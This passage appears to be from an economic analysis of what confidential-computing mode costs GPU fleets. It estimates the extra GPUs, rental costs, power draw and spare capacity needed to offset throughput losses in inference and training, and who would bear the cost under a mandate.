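| Training job | Slowdown factor | Extra GPUs | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 1.11 | 11,000 | $484 million |
| Dense, 16-bit | 1.13 | 13,000 | $572 million |
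| Dense, 8-bit | 1.24 | 24,000 | $1.06 billion |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.22 | 21,951 | $965 million |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.48 | 47,710 | $2.10 billion |

All five jobs ran inside one server, so the table describes a fleet that runs 12,500 separate jobs. Extra servers let the operator keep finishing the same number of jobs per month, but they don't make any one job faster. A developer could also keep the fleet as it is and accept the delay. A 90-day job would then take 102 days at a factor of 1.13 and 133 days at 1.48.

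A single large run across the whole fleet could lose far more performance. In the earlier estimate for slow network traffic, which assumed 2 seconds of computation per step and no overlap between computation and communication, each step grew from 2.6 to 5.5 seconds. The operator would need more than 100,000 extra GPUs to make up for that slowdown, and the additional servers would create more traffic. Nobody has measured such a run, so this is the most uncertain estimate here.

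Most fleets do both inference and training. If half the GPUs run tuned inference at a 3% loss and half run 16-bit dense training, the operator needs 1,546 + 6,500 = 8,046 more GPUs. Calculating each half separately is more accurate than averaging the losses first, though the difference is small at these loss levels.

### Power

Rental prices already include electricity, so adding a power bill would count it twice. Power still matters to an operator whose data centre has no spare supply.

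On tuned software, confidential mode barely changes the power needed for the same output. Asad and Grunseid recorded 728 watts per GPU on a well-configured server, so the fleet's GPUs would draw 72.8 MW with confidential mode off. Confidential mode reduces output by 1.7%, and making up that loss would take 101,736 GPUs in total. They would draw 72.4 MW, because each GPU uses slightly less power in confidential mode.

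Stock software raises the fleet's total power draw because the GPUs keep drawing power while they wait. A fleet that performed like Asad and Grunseid's stock Qwen3-8B server would need 64% more GPUs to restore its output, and would draw 88.9 MW instead of 68.7 MW. Neither figure includes CPUs, networking or cooling, which the additional servers would also need.

GPUs draw more power during training. Asad and Grunseid measured 960 watts per GPU in normal mode during 16-bit dense training, and less in confidential mode. The 13,000 extra GPUs for that job would therefore add at most about 12.5 MW.

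An operator that owns its data centre pays mostly up front. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre takes $38 billion in initial spending and $0.9 billion a year in operating costs. The initial spending comes to $38,000 per kilowatt of capacity, so a B300 at the 1,100-watt limit in NVIDIA's benchmark accounts for at least $41,800, before its share of CPUs and cooling. The extra GPUs would cost at least $129 million to offset a 3% loss and $1.39 billion to offset a 25% loss, paid once for the life of the equipment.

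### Days of falling AI costs

These sums are easier to judge against the speed at which AI is getting cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The time this trend needs to cancel a slowdown factor s is

days = 365 × ln(s) / ln(13).

For a 3% loss, s is 1/0.97 and the answer is 4.3 days. A 25% loss takes 41 days.

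Other estimates show a slower decline. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work that found the cost of solving problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell by a factor of only 3.23 a year. Hardware improves more slowly still. Roodman and Bye (2026) write in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of a benchmark score has fallen six times faster than the price of computing. If they are comparing exponential rates, computing gets about 1.53 times cheaper each year.

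| Feature | AI costs fall 13-fold a year | 3.23-fold | Computing alone, 1.53-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily 5-second check | 12 minutes | 26 minutes | 71 minutes |
| Inference, 3% loss | 4 days | 9 days | 26 days |
| Inference, 7.5% loss | 11 days | 24 days | 67 days |
| Training, factor of 1.13 | 17 days | 38 days | 104 days |
| Inference, 25% loss | 41 days | 90 days | 246 days |
| Inference, 39% loss | 70 days | 154 days | 422 days |

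The main weakness of this comparison is that the same trend also benefits rivals without the feature. An operator with a 25% loss stays 41 days behind for as long as the loss lasts, and each day a rival with the same fleet produces a third more. A four-day lag would rarely decide a contract or a race to release a model, but a lag of several weeks might.

The trend is also measured at a fixed level of performance. Developers at the frontier tend to spend their savings on larger models and harder tasks, so they notice missing capacity even when last year's tasks cost almost nothing. The 13-fold figure is also a poor guide to training costs, because it describes the cost of using models.

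*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents rose during 2026 while token prices fell. In Sarı's index, the median on-demand price for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although the available models and providers changed over that time. An operator that waits for falling AI prices to offset the cost of its extra GPUs could find that those GPUs have become more expensive.

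### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from tuned inference with a 3% loss and changes one assumption at a time. The higher price, $10.85 an hour for a B300 in late November, comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The 14.4% loss is Asad and Grunseid's result for 256-token answers on patched software.

| Change | Extra GPUs | Cost per year |
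|---|---|---|
| None | 3,093 | $136 million |
| Confidential mode on half the fleet | 1,546 | $68 million |
| Price of $10.85 an hour | 3,093 | $294 million |
| Short answers, 14.4% loss | 16,822 | $740 million |
| Stock software, 25% loss | 33,333 | $1.47 billion |
| Stock software, 39% loss | 63,934 | $2.81 billion |

Serving software affects the cost by far the most and can raise it 11- to 21-fold. The kind of work has the next largest effect. Doubling the rental price only doubles the cost, so a better price estimate would help much less than knowing which serving software the fleet runs and how long its answers are.

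The GPU generation also matters, because newer chips lose more performance and cost more to rent. Verma and Drean's planning figure for busy Hopper servers on stock vLLM is a 14% loss. Making that up would take 16,279 extra GPUs, which would cost $657 million a year at the on-demand H200 price. Making up a 25% loss on B300s would take 33,333 extra GPUs and cost $2.72 billion a year at the on-demand B300 price, though a B300 fleet also does more work than an H200 fleet of the same size.

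### Spare capacity

All of these estimates assume a full fleet. If the busiest hour uses only a share u of normal capacity, the requirement falls to

extra GPUs = 100,000 × (u / (1 − t) − 1),

or to zero when the result is negative.

| Throughput loss | Fleet full at peak | 90% used at peak | 75% used at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,093 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.5% | 8,108 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 33,333 | 20,000 | 0 |
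| 39% | 63,934 | 47,541 | 22,951 |

A reserve of a tenth of the fleet is enough to absorb any of the performance losses that remain after tuning, though queues would grow at the busiest hour and the operator would have fewer spares to replace broken machines.

Whether the reserve is free depends on what else the owner could do with it. At Epoch AI's rate, the operating costs for 1.1 kilowatts of capacity are only about $1,000 a year, but the owner could perhaps rent the same GPU out for $44,000. The market sends mixed signals about that. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describe AI startups with more rented servers than they can use. Yet Sarı could confirm availability for only 10% of B300 listings and 15% of B200 listings in early November, which suggests that an idle Blackwell GPU would find a customer. (Those percentages count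 catalogue entries rather than physical chips.)

### Who pays

A cloud customer who wants privacy may accept a higher price for confidential mode. If the provider passes on the whole cost, a 3% loss of throughput raises the price per token by 3.1%, and a 25% loss raises it by 33%.

If the rule applies to one provider but not its rivals, that provider will find it hard to charge more. Phillips attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and a provider in such a market would probably have to absorb most of the overhead. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion. If the overhead applied to all of that spending, a 3% loss would add about $1.2 billion a year and a 25% loss about $13 billion. Both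 are upper estimates, since confidential mode doesn't slow down everything the money pays for.

A universal mandate would remove this disadvantage only between companies with equally good software. A company with a 3% loss would still get 29% more output from each GPU than a competitor with a 25% loss (0.97 / 0.75 = 1.29), and companies outside the mandate's reach would keep their full output. But the mandate would give the developers of vLLM and SGLang a strong reason to turn the fixes on by default, which would help thousands of small operators who could never justify writing the fixes themselves.

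The replacement formula also fails if every operator needs more GPUs at once. One operator can rent 3,093 more without changing the market much, but the whole industry can't quickly buy 3% more, let alone 33%. Until chipmakers produced the additional GPUs, total output would fall by t and rents would rise. Companies that already owned GPUs to rent out would gain from the higher rents, and NVIDIA would gain by selling the additional GPUs. NVIDIA also controls the drivers and firmware behind much of the overhead, so a regulator that mandated confidential mode might want to limit the permitted slowdown.
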